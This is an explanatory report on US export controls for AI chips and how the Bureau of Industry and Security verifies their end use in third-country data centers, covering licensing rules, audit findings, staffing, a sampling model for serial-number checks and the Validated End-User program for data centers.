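# End-Use Verification of Licensed AI Data Centers in Third Countries

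## What regulators need to verify, and why

In end-use verification, officials try to find out whether a sensitive product that a government allowed to be exported reached the stated buyer, stayed at the stated place and served the stated purpose. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. Companies usually sell them inside servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its hardest AI chip cases are often in third countries, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which may lawfully receive the chips but from which the chips can be sent on to China.

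### Why the chips need a license

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the controls a year later, it explained its reasons at length in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). AI models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian technology to the armed forces, also makes it hard for a seller to tell which Chinese purchases will stay civilian. BIS's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms to the list of dangers.

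A license is BIS's permission for a particular export, often with conditions attached. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whether a seller needs one depends on how the item is classified, where it is going, who will use it and what for, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The EAR continue to apply after the first sale. US agencies say that "the law follows the goods", a phrase quoted in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The regulations cover a "reexport" from one foreign country to another and a transfer between two parties inside the same country. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur who ships a server to Shenzhen therefore needs US permission, although neither the reseller nor the buyer is American.

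Under the "foreign direct product" rules, the United States also claims jurisdiction over some goods that foreign factories make with US technology, even if those goods have never been in the United States. Enforcing that jurisdiction is harder than claiming it. BIS can act on its own to impose a civil penalty on a foreign reseller, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict the person and then obtain extradition.

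### Which chips count: total processing performance

The regulations sort chips by a number called total processing performance (TPP). It combines how many operations a chip can perform per second, at its theoretical peak, with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers, by convention, count each step as two operations, so an engineer can usually calculate TPP by multiplying the operations figure on a datasheet by the bit length. In the 2023 rule's example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives a TPP of 4,800, and so does 600 trillion at 8 bits. The main threshold for control is 4,800, but a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also controlled if it has at least 5.92 TPP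 per square millimeter of silicon.

Nvidia advertises the most common server version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure relies on a shortcut for matrices in which many entries are zero. BIS counts only "dense" performance, which excludes the shortcut and is half as much. The chip's TPP is therefore about 989.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. Regulators can also add up the TPP of all the chips in a building. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies above 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 760 H100s.

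### From the designer to the cloud customer

A chip can pass through five companies. The designer, such as Nvidia, sells to a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. The server maker sells to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller, and the reseller to the company that operates the data center. The operator may then rent out the computing power to cloud customers, who never handle the hardware. Many sales involve fewer companies, since some large buyers deal directly with the designer or the server maker.

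There are only a few big distributors, and Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors almost always reach final customers through resellers, which are mostly small firms, numerous and spread over the world. The original seller usually loses track of the chip at this stage. It may not know whom the resellers invoiced, and to find out it would need the records of foreign companies that have no obligation to it. Even a seller that deals directly with the operator loses track of who uses the chips once they are rented out, because the operator holds the list of who logs in.

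Nvidia or a server maker is liable for what a reseller later does with the chips only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them, that is, to move or resell them to a place or user the rules do not allow. Since 1996 the legal definition of knowledge has included "reason to know" and "an awareness of a high probability", as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, create a duty to inquire, and a company may not protect itself by avoiding the information. In May 2025 BIS published new red flags for AI chips, including an unknown installation address, a data center that cannot show it has the power or cooling to run the servers, and a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

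BIS has started to use the wider meaning of knowledge. In July 2025 a maker of chip-design software agreed to pay $140 million in parallel civil and criminal settlements. Morgan Lewis describes the BIS settlement as the first of its kind to rest on "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability. Other parts of the EAR don't require knowledge. A company breaks the rules, whatever it believed, if it ships a controlled chip without the license its destination requires or sells without a license to a firm on BIS's Entity List of restricted parties. The EAR also has a catch-all, General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone, including data center operators and banks, from selling, storing, financing, using or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to.

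The knowledge standard encourages sellers to ask good questions before a sale. But a seller that received plausible answers has little legal reason to return a year later and count the servers, unless a new red flag appears.

### Location, end user and end use

Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information to determine, with high confidence, whether someone has violated the controls. They divide it into three checks: location (where the chips are), end user (whether the company acquiring them is what it appears to be), and end use (what the computing power is for). A sale can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

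Regulators need to verify where chips are because exporters can misstate their destination, as ALX Solutions, a small California company, is accused of doing. The company was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it sold. According to charges the Justice Department announced in August 2025, its owners shipped chips to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, named the forwarders on the paperwork as the final recipients, and had the chips sent on to China. The company also failed an end-use check in Singapore, in which US officials visit to confirm who the foreign buyer is and what happened to the goods.

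To verify the end user, regulators need to know who really owns and controls the buyer. Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, ordered AI chips and, prosecutors allege, produced fake contracts to show that they were for customers in Malaysia and Thailand. Janford had received nearly $4 million by wire from China. Morrison Foerster recounts this case and another in which the money also came from somewhere other than the customer named on the documents. An inspector would have learned more about Janford from its bank statements than from counting servers.

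Chips can be misused without smuggling or forged documents. Suppose a genuine Malaysian company buys H100s and keeps them in Johor, but a Chinese developer rents them over the internet to train a model. BIS recognized part of this problem in 2023, when it restricted sales to Chinese-owned data centers abroad because their owners could use them to continue training models. The restriction depended on who owned the buyer, so Chinese developers could still rent chips from other companies.

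Until November 2026, Chinese companies could, for the most part, lawfully rent computing capacity in third-country data centers. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In May 2025, however, BIS warned operators that training models for Chinese customers could fall under older prohibitions on support for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The November 2026 rule goes further and includes statements about the legal status of earlier rental deals that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable". Before the rule, an inspector who found a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia had in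 many cases not found a violation, even though Washington disliked the practice.

### Where a license was required, and when

The first controls, in October 2022, required licenses for China, and BIS added Macau in January 2023. A further rule, in force from November 17, 2023, extended the requirement to countries in three of the EAR's lists: Country Group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). It exempted countries also in groups A:5 or A:6, which are largely allies and partners. The stated purpose was to stop chips from reaching China through the newly covered countries. The United Arab Emirates is in D:4 and in neither exempt group, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. Saudi Arabia is in the same position. Singapore and Malaysia are in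 none of the three D groups.

| Destination | From October 2022 | From November 17, 2023 | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | License (Macau only from January 2023) | License | License |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | No general requirement | License | License |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | No general requirement | Only for buyers with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country | License, except for US-owned buyers that meet the conditions |
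| Close allies such as Japan and the UK | No general requirement | Only for buyers with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country | Only for buyers with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country |

The 2023 rule required a license for exports to the Gulf but did not ban them. BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, in which case it presumed denial.

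The stricter AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded it only in November 2026. Accounts of the change differ slightly. Morrison Foerster writes that the new rule "restores" the license requirement for the D groups, while BIS treats that requirement as already current. On either reading, before November 2026 an ordinary sale to a data center in Abu Dhabi needed a license, while one to a data center in Johor did not.

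Licensing gives BIS a record of the named end user and the approved quantity. An inspector needs a record of which chips should be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there. BIS also visited buyers in countries without a license requirement, as the ALX case shows, but it had no license terms to hold them to.

Much of the suspected diversion ran through those same countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compiles allegations from indictments and press investigations, which together cover diverted or missing chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Roughly 111,000 of these, or two-fifths, are attributed to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centers appear to hold far fewer chips than it imported. Most of these allegations are unproven, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.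 Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025, detected or not, is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A license requirement for Malaysia might not have stopped this traffic, because a smuggler who can forge a contract can also put a false customer on a license application. But it would have let BIS ask questions before shipment and given it a file to compare with what its officers later found.

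### Who can check

BIS has the legal authority to verify end use, but its staff is small for the number of chips in circulation. It can review export documents, send officers abroad, and refuse the next license. To check anything inside a foreign company, however, it needs the cooperation of the company or the host government.

The exporter knows the product best and deals with the customer before anyone else does. It sometimes visits the customer's site, though its reasons may be commercial. Epoch AI cites a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese appliance company. The order's size triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted.

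Only operators can continuously observe both the racks and the customer accounts, so regulators need their records to verify end use. But operators also get their revenue from the customers they would be reporting. The EAR's general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs, but BIS requires them, along with reports twice a year, from data centers in its Validated End-User program, which approves foreign operators in advance.

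Host governments can secure access that BIS cannot. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone can trace chips through foreign companies in practice without formal cooperation between governments, because tracing requires company records and possibly site visits. But a host government may want the data centers more than the inspections. To counter this, the November 2026 rule exposes countries that tolerate evasion to possible import restrictions or tighter license requirements.

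Outside auditors could do some of the counting and some of the review of customer records. Avellar and Grunewald favor having BIS accredit these auditors, because its own staff cannot grow as fast as the trade. No accreditation system exists yet, so an exporter or operator that hires an auditor has no BIS standard for who is qualified.

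## How US end-use checks work, and what auditors found

BIS checks AI chips abroad with the same procedure it uses for every other export it controls. Each end-use check covers a single export transaction. Officials do a pre-license check before shipment to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and a post-shipment verification after delivery to find out what happened to the goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) gives the most detailed public description of the procedure.

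### From shipping record to rating

To find candidates for checks, BIS export compliance specialists search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for transactions that look risky. They set priorities using a targeting strategy that BIS issues each year. The strategy covers both licensed and unlicensed exports. A specialist proposes a check, and a supervisor approves it.

The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company, or both, and whoever will make the visit arranges it through the US embassy. BIS needs their cooperation to get inside, but the notice also gives a dishonest operator time to stage equipment for the inspector.

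An export control officer, a BIS official stationed at an embassy or consulate, usually visits the shipment's final destination in person. In countries outside any officer's area, special agents based in the United States make the visit under a program called Sentinel. Before the visit, the specialist tries to get the exporter's license with all its conditions, the shipping documents, the invoice, and pictures or technical specifications of the product, though BIS does not require specialists to obtain them. The officer tries to account for the items at the site and confirm that the company is using them as intended, then writes a trip report and recommends a rating.

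In the documentation step, the specialist enters the results in BIS's case-management database. The supervisor decides the final rating and closes the check. The last step is to act on the result, and the required action depends on which of the three possible ratings the check received.

| Rating | What it means | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The buyer is using the item in full compliance with the license and US export rules | Nothing |
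| Unfavorable | There are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion | The specialist adds the parties to an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | The specialist adds the parties to the watch list and may nominate them to the Unverified List |

An investigative lead is a record that something needs a closer look, and it can become a criminal or administrative case. An unverified rating may mean that the company refused to cooperate, that the officer could not find the company or enter its building (sometimes because the host government blocked the visit), or that nobody could say where the item was. The category therefore includes both firms that have moved offices and smugglers who refuse to let the officer in.

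BIS uses the watch list to flag companies for extra screening when they apply for an export license. Before November 2026, a watch-list entry did little to stop a Malaysian company from buying AI chips, because most purchases didn't require a license application. The Unverified List is public, so sellers can also see which companies are on it. But BIS guidance lets specialists decide whether to nominate a company for it, and they seldom did in the cases the auditors examined.

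### How many checks, and how many officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks, and the other 1,786 took place after shipment. These figures cover all the goods that BIS controls, with no separate count for AI chips. The total has grown from 1,033 checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

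In calendar 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 license applications and made roughly one pre-license check for every 565. It therefore almost always decides on a license from documents alone, though many applications surely concern familiar buyers and ordinary goods. The agencies that review applications with BIS don't always have all the documents. BIS writes reports on the risk posed by particular foreign buyers and keeps them on a classified site that few officials at the Defense and Energy departments can access. Energy Department officials told GAO that they sometimes don't know such a report exists.

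Export control officers made about 88 percent of the fiscal 2025 checks, or some 1,620. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, from mid-2025, puts the number of these officers overseas at 12, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei, and calls this "far too few". If those 12 made all the officers' checks, they averaged about 135 each in the year, or slightly more than one every two working days, in addition to liaising with foreign governments.

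Singapore was the only post in Southeast Asia, and Dubai was the only one in the Gulf. BIS did not say how many officers worked at each, but with 12 officers across ten cities and at least one in each city, the two posts together had at most four. Those officers were also responsible for checking every other type of controlled product.

The overseas staff has since about doubled. BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad by July 2026, according to Jeffrey Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee as head of BIS. Kessler did not break the number down by region, so the current staffing for Southeast Asia and the Gulf is uncertain. Even if half of the new officials had gone to those two regions, the regions would have about ten officials between them.

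### The budget for fiscal 2027

Kessler asked Congress for enough money to raise the number of export control officers overseas from 25 to 65. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that the 40 additional officers would monitor end use abroad. The whole enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, and its budget from $122 million to $301 million. The request for BIS as a whole was $450 million and 1,077 positions.

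For fiscal 2026, the year before, BIS had asked for $303 million, but the House Appropriations Committee lists the final amount as $235 million. The House committee approved its 2027 spending bill 32 to 28 in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). A summary by the committee's Democrats shows that the bill includes the full $450 million for BIS. The Senate committee's draft of November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), has $414,189,000, about $36 million less. Either figure would be a very large increase over 2026.

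Neither bill had become law by early December. Congress had not finished its annual spending bills and was funding the government at existing levels through a stopgap that expires on December 11 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On December 3, Senate leaders took a procedural step toward another stopgap, combined with the annual defense policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The White House has reportedly suggested extending funding to March 31. If Congress agrees and makes no exception for BIS, the agency will spend half of fiscal 2027 at roughly its 2026 funding level, and the 40 extra officers will be delayed.

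It is also hard to tell whether 65 is the right number. GAO found in June 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS had last made one in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials said "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the annual request. They also said they had used a staffing model to get their numbers, but they did not give it to GAO. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a plan.

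The request could still be reasonable, since an agency can be short of staff even if it can't say by how much. License applications rose by 53 percent and end-use checks by 46 percent between 2013 and 2023, while enforcement positions grew by 44 percent between 2013 and 2024. But with no published estimate of how long a check takes or how many sites need one, Congress can't work out what 40 more officers would achieve.

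### The Russia and Belarus audit

The May 2026 audit assessed how well BIS used end-use checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 to detect goods on their way to Russia and Belarus. BIS was refusing licenses for high-risk goods to both countries, so specialists concentrated on shipments to other countries that might be sent on to those two. Onward shipment is also the main worry about AI chips in third countries.

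BIS recorded 2,988 checks in its database for the two years and marked 676 of them as mainly about Russia or Belarus. It rated 544 of the 676 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors read the files of 157 checks, which included all the unfavorable and unverified ones and 25 favorable ones that they selected by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen the checks, and those specialists' supervisors.

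The auditors found that most of the specialists did not know of BIS's targeting strategy or did not use it. One specialist looked for transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None had made a risk assessment for their region or kept records of the analysis behind their choices. They largely searched through millions of shipping records by hand, using spreadsheets to keep track, and a senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". The Inspector General had reported similar problems in 2020, and BIS responded with written guides, but these explained only how to enter data.

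Record-keeping was also poor. For 111 of the 157 checks, or 71 percent, the database lacked shipping records or other evidence, such as photographs from the visit. When the auditors asked, specialists produced further documents for 79 of them. For seven, they found nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors had therefore often approved a rating based only on a summary.

The follow-up failures are the most serious, because they concern companies that had already failed a check. Specialists opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks. Of the 94 unverified checks, only 26 led to a timely entry on the watch list. In 23 cases the entry came more than a year after the check closed, once after 706 days, and in 15 it never came. Specialists made 19 of the entries only after the auditors had asked about them. Even fewer unverified checks led to a listing on the public Unverified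 List, with none of the 29 from 2022 and only 8 of the 65 from 2023 doing so. One company had not responded to the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, although its papers listed the buyer there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

The auditors reviewed every failed check but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, so the 71 percent describes the files they read and can't be applied to all 676. For those 25, they looked only at whether documents supported the rating. They did not go back to any site. The audit is good evidence that BIS mishandled bad results, but it doesn't show how often BIS gave a good rating to a company that was cheating, which is the more worrying mistake for AI chips.

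BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It called a cost study of automated targeting tools redundant because work on such tools was already under way, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted that recommendation as met. BIS refused the remaining recommendation, to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush through visits to meet it. The Inspector General's office replied that BIS already sets end-use check targets in its annual performance plan, and asked it to reconsider.

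BIS also objected to the auditors' statement that it checks less than 1 percent of exported items, pointing out that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction or carry little risk, like farm products. The objection is fair. It would be more useful to compare the number of checks with the number of shipments of sensitive goods to risky destinations, but neither side supplied that second figure.

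BIS also argued that almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks had ended in something other than a favorable rating, which it took as proof that the checks work. Of the 676 checks, only 38 (5.6 percent) ended in an unfavorable rating. In another 94 (13.9 percent), the officer could not reach a conclusion. These results show that visits find problems that paperwork missed, but not what share of the problems they find, because specialists chose shipments that looked suspicious and nobody knows what a random selection would have found.

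### The China and Hong Kong audit

A month later the same office, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, published a narrower study, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). It covers post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong, and examines whether BIS made the visits it had approved and dealt with the results on time. BIS guidance gives specialists ten days to submit a favorable result to their supervisor and five days to submit any other.

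The auditors examined all 642 verifications that BIS approved between October 2019 and September 2024 and found 99 still open in the database. In 23 of those cases, nobody had made the visit. The shipments in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million in total, and their contents are redacted from the public version at BIS's request. In most of the other 76 cases, the visit had taken place but the specialist had not submitted the result. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more. As a result, specialists had opened no investigative lead in 5 cases and had left Chinese companies off the watch list in 13.

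BIS's managers learned all this from the auditors. The database can't send a reminder when a check is overdue, so a supervisor has to open each record to find out, and BIS had no routine for reviewing the records. BIS plans to replace the database rather than add reminders.

Based on the audit's figures, BIS selected roughly one in 14,600 US exports to China and Hong Kong for verification, which is more exact than "less than 1 percent". The two received about 9.35 million exports over the five years. The rate was highest in fiscal 2023, at about one in 8,000. BIS's objection about harmless goods applies to these ratios too.

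BIS agreed to both recommendations: to monitor each verification from approval to closure, and to report regularly to the head of enforcement. It disputed the finding that it "has not taken adequate action" in China and Hong Kong, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and it attributed the weaknesses to the previous administration. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that these checks are BIS's main way of confirming that nobody has diverted an export. BIS can investigate and fine someone once it has a reason to suspect them, and a missed visit can deprive it of that reason.

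### What carries over to data centers

Neither audit examined AI data centers in third countries. The checks in the Russia and Belarus audit all predate the license requirement for the Gulf, and the other audit covers only China and Hong Kong. The findings apply more to some parts of the procedure than to others.

The weaknesses in records and follow-up probably apply to AI chips too, because they come from BIS's database and its lack of written procedures, which affect checks on every kind of good. Specialists learned of the October 2022 controls on AI chips by email, for example. An inspector would normally use the invoice and shipping papers to find out which chips should be in a building, but these were often missing from the files. If a reseller can't account for its servers, adding it to a watch list two years later will do little about the orders it placed in the meantime.

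Large data centers are easy to target for checks because each occupies a known building, draws a great deal of power and receives very expensive equipment from a handful of manufacturers. BIS could in principle visit every large site that holds controlled chips, even though it checks only tiny percentages of exports overall. Small resellers are harder to find. The trading firm with a false address in Hong Kong resembles the intermediaries in AI chip smuggling cases, and a specialist has to look for such firms in the same shipping records with the same tools.

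An export control officer can rate a machine tool by looking at where it is and what it is making. In a data center, the officer also has to judge the operator's customer records, and the auditors did not test whether officers can do this.

An officer checks a data center against the terms of its license, so if a reporting duty or a limit on customers has been removed from the license, the officer will not check for it. Defense Department officials told GAO of seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the reviewing agencies had already agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases. It said that the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made in three of those cases and did not fit the transaction in the other two. GAO did not say what goods were involved.

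### How many serial numbers to check

BIS rejected setting a number of checks on the grounds that any number would be arbitrary. The number of chips to check within a single building, at least, need not be arbitrary. An officer with a complete list of the chips that should be there can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

Suppose that a share *f* of the listed chips is missing. Each draw then has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that *n* draws in a row all do so is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of drawing at least one missing chip is:

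P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 percent of the chips are missing and the officer draws 59 at random, the probability P of catching at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95 percent. Fifty-nine draws work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000, so a single visit can test even a very large site. They work slightly better in a small facility, because each chip the officer finds leaves a larger share of missing ones among the rest.

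This result depends on the officer choosing chips from the exporter's list. If the officer instead picks racks and reads the numbers off the machines, the sample includes only chips that are present, so the check can't reveal that others are missing. An operator can defeat the check by choosing which racks to show.

The draws must also be independent. AI chips are usually installed eight to a server, and a smuggler is likely to take whole servers. If an officer saves time by checking 59 chips in eight neighboring servers, this amounts to about eight draws, and the chance of finding that servers are missing falls from 95 percent to about 34 percent. Checking one chip in each of 59 servers would be better. The officer would also have to see the chip itself, since a serial number on a server's case doesn't prove that the chips are still inside.

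Missing chips are harder to detect if the operator replaces a missing machine with an older or fake one and copies the label. If the officer recognizes a substitute with probability *d*, each draw exposes a missing chip with probability *d* × *f*, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *df*)^*n*. Nobody has published a measured value for *d*, so this example uses one in five for illustration. With 5 percent missing and 59 draws, the chance of detection drops to about 45 percent. The officer needs 299 draws to get back to 95 percent.

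| Share of chips missing | Draws for a 95% chance, if the officer always recognizes a substitute | Draws for a 95% chance, if the officer recognizes one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 5% | 59 | 299 |
| 20% | 14 | 74 |

A proper sample makes large thefts easy to detect, but small ones take a great deal of work to find if the operator has disguised them. The right-hand column is still optimistic because it assumes that the officer has an independent chance of spotting each substitute. If the operator has used the same good fake throughout, an officer who is fooled by one will be fooled by all of them. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the officer can spot this type of fake. Then 59 draws give about a 19 percent chance of detection, and more draws cannot raise it above 20 percent. At that point, better training or a technical test of the chip would help more than a larger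 sample.

These figures all assume that an officer visits the site. Suppose BIS inspected one data center in ten at random each year, and each inspection had a 95 percent chance of catching an operator missing 5 percent of its chips. That operator would face about a 9.5 percent chance of being caught each year, and about 26 percent over three years. With honest samples of this size, having enough officers to visit twice as many sites would nearly double the yearly chance, while checking more serial numbers at each site would add almost nothing.

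## The Data Center Validated End-User program, 2024 onward

BIS can also vet a buyer thoroughly once and then let suppliers ship to it without a license. It has done this since 2007 under the Validated End-User (VEU) program, which it opened to data centers abroad in October 2024. A data center that joined would get its chips sooner. In return, it would accept inspections and limits on its customers, and report to BIS twice a year on which chips it held and who used them.

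### The 2007 program

The original program served companies in China and India. Most of the Chinese sites belonged to chipmakers and their suppliers, and an entry for the US equipment maker Applied Materials dates from October 2007. According to an archived BIS description, *Validated End-User Program*, any exporter could ship an eligible item to these companies as soon as the order came in, and the buyer no longer had to worry that BIS might turn down an application.

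The original VEU program's conditions were fairly light. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), approved companies could use the goods only for civil purposes. Foreign firms that reexported goods to a VEU had to report to BIS once a year, but the VEU filed no regular report on what it held. This made some sense for a factory, which mostly uses its own equipment. But a data center can give a stranger access to its computing power in minutes, so BIS wrote stricter conditions for data centers.

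### Who could apply in October 2024

BIS published the new rule in the Federal Register (2024) on October 2, and it took effect the same day. The program covered any country for which AI chips needed a license, except those in Country Group D:5. Data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were therefore eligible, but an ordinary data center in Malaysia did not yet need a license and had no reason to apply. The program's inspections and reports did not cover the countries through which much of the suspected diversion ran.

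An operator could apply for itself, or a supplier could apply on its behalf. An operator that was refused could still seek ordinary licenses. Approval covered almost any controlled item the data center needed, including AI chips and networking equipment. BIS excluded certain military items and goods controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons.

BIS tied each approval to particular buildings. An approved company could move servers between its own approved sites in the same country. It needed separate permission to send a server abroad, and it could not use the approval to transfer one to another company in the same city.

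### What the application had to contain

An applicant first had to describe its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures. It also had to describe any dealings with governments, armed forces, or companies on either BIS's Entity List or its list of military end users. It had to give a physical address for every site, and BIS did not accept post office boxes.

The applicant then listed the chips it wanted and explained why the data center needed them. A "technology control plan" stated how much computing power each use required, so reviewers could notice an order far too large for its stated purpose.

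BIS also asked for a list of current and potential customers, unless a law or another exceptional circumstance prevented the applicant from providing one. This was easy for a company building a data center for a single large tenant, but a new cloud company would have had trouble naming customers who might not sign up for another two years. BIS dealt with this by treating everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact, so the company had to report any material change promptly, even while its application was pending.

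The security section covered guards, round-the-clock monitoring, rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the network, the network's design and service providers, and plans for keeping logs and reporting incidents. A cloud provider also had to explain how it identified its tenants and controlled their access. The logs could be very important to an inspector because they may be the only record of who used a chip the month before.

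The supply-chain requirement was especially demanding. In its explanation of the rule, BIS asked for a plan to keep out "prohibited technology" and "prohibited vendors", but the binding text required a plan to keep out all Chinese-origin equipment and all Chinese vendors. Read literally, the binding text could cover even a fan or a cable, so an applicant would have wanted to know how strictly BIS meant it.

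Finally, someone with authority to bind the company signed a statement accepting the restrictions and agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. This consent helps with one weakness of ordinary end-use checks. An operator that turned inspectors away would be breaking a promise on which its status depended, although the host government could still keep them out.

### How the agencies decided

The End-User Review Committee, with members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, judged each application. It considered the applicant's compliance record, relationships with US and foreign firms, technology plans, and ability to prevent chip diversion and the misuse of computing power. It also weighed the host country's export controls and could ask for a site visit before deciding.

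BIS wrote that the agencies would also consider whether the host government had given assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology, and that an interested company's government would need to approach the Commerce and State departments to give them. BIS stated this expectation in its explanation of the rule. The program's criteria, in section 748.15 of the regulations, mention the host country's export controls but not assurances. Even so, a company whose government wouldn't approach the departments had poor prospects.

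A successful applicant received a letter listing the items it could buy and the conditions it had to meet. BIS tailored the conditions to the risk, and one example it gave was a promise not to provide computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". With such a condition, BIS could restrict Chinese companies' rental of computing power by agreement, two years before it did so by general rule.

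### One operator, from application to first report

Suppose a Saudi cloud company wants 10,000 H100 chips, in 1,250 eight-chip servers, for a new data center near Riyadh. Suppose also that the October 2024 rules stay unchanged. The dates below are invented.

In October the company sends BIS its application, with floor plans, a network diagram and the names of 12 expected customers. Saudi officials contact the Commerce and State departments. In January US officials visit the half-finished building. The committee approves the company in March, and BIS adds the company's name, address and eligible items to Supplement No. 7, the public list of validated end users.

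Before the first delivery, each supplier must obtain a certificate in which the company confirms how it will use the servers and agrees to follow the VEU rules. Each supplier must also notify the company in writing of what it is sending under the VEU authorization. An American server maker ships 800 servers from the United States in April and May, and a distributor in Singapore reexports the other 450 in June, all without needing a license.

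The company must send BIS its first report, covering January through June, by July 15. The report includes an inventory of the items received, with the date each arrived and who accepted it. It also describes how the company is using the computing power and lists its customers and what each one does. The distributor files its own report on the 450 servers, giving their destination, quantity, value and export classification number. The American server maker does not have to file such a report, but BIS can see its 800 servers in US shipping records.

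### What the inventory report can reveal

With these records, BIS can do some simple bookkeeping:

Expected stock = opening stock + deliveries − approved transfers − retired equipment

In the example, the opening stock is zero, deliveries total 800 + 450 = 1,250 servers, and no servers have left. If the company reports 1,210 servers on June 30, then 40 servers, holding 320 chips, are unaccounted for. They may still be in transit, in which case the company's next report should show that they arrived in July. If it doesn't, BIS can ask where the 40 servers are and call the supplier that shipped them.

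The comparison can also reveal fraud by someone other than the company. Any exporter can ship to a VEU without a license, so a smuggler might put an approved company's name on the paperwork and send the servers elsewhere. If shipping records showed 1,450 servers going to the Saudi company, and the company had honestly reported 1,250, BIS would learn that someone was probably using its name. BIS could not detect this fraud from Washington without the company's own figures.

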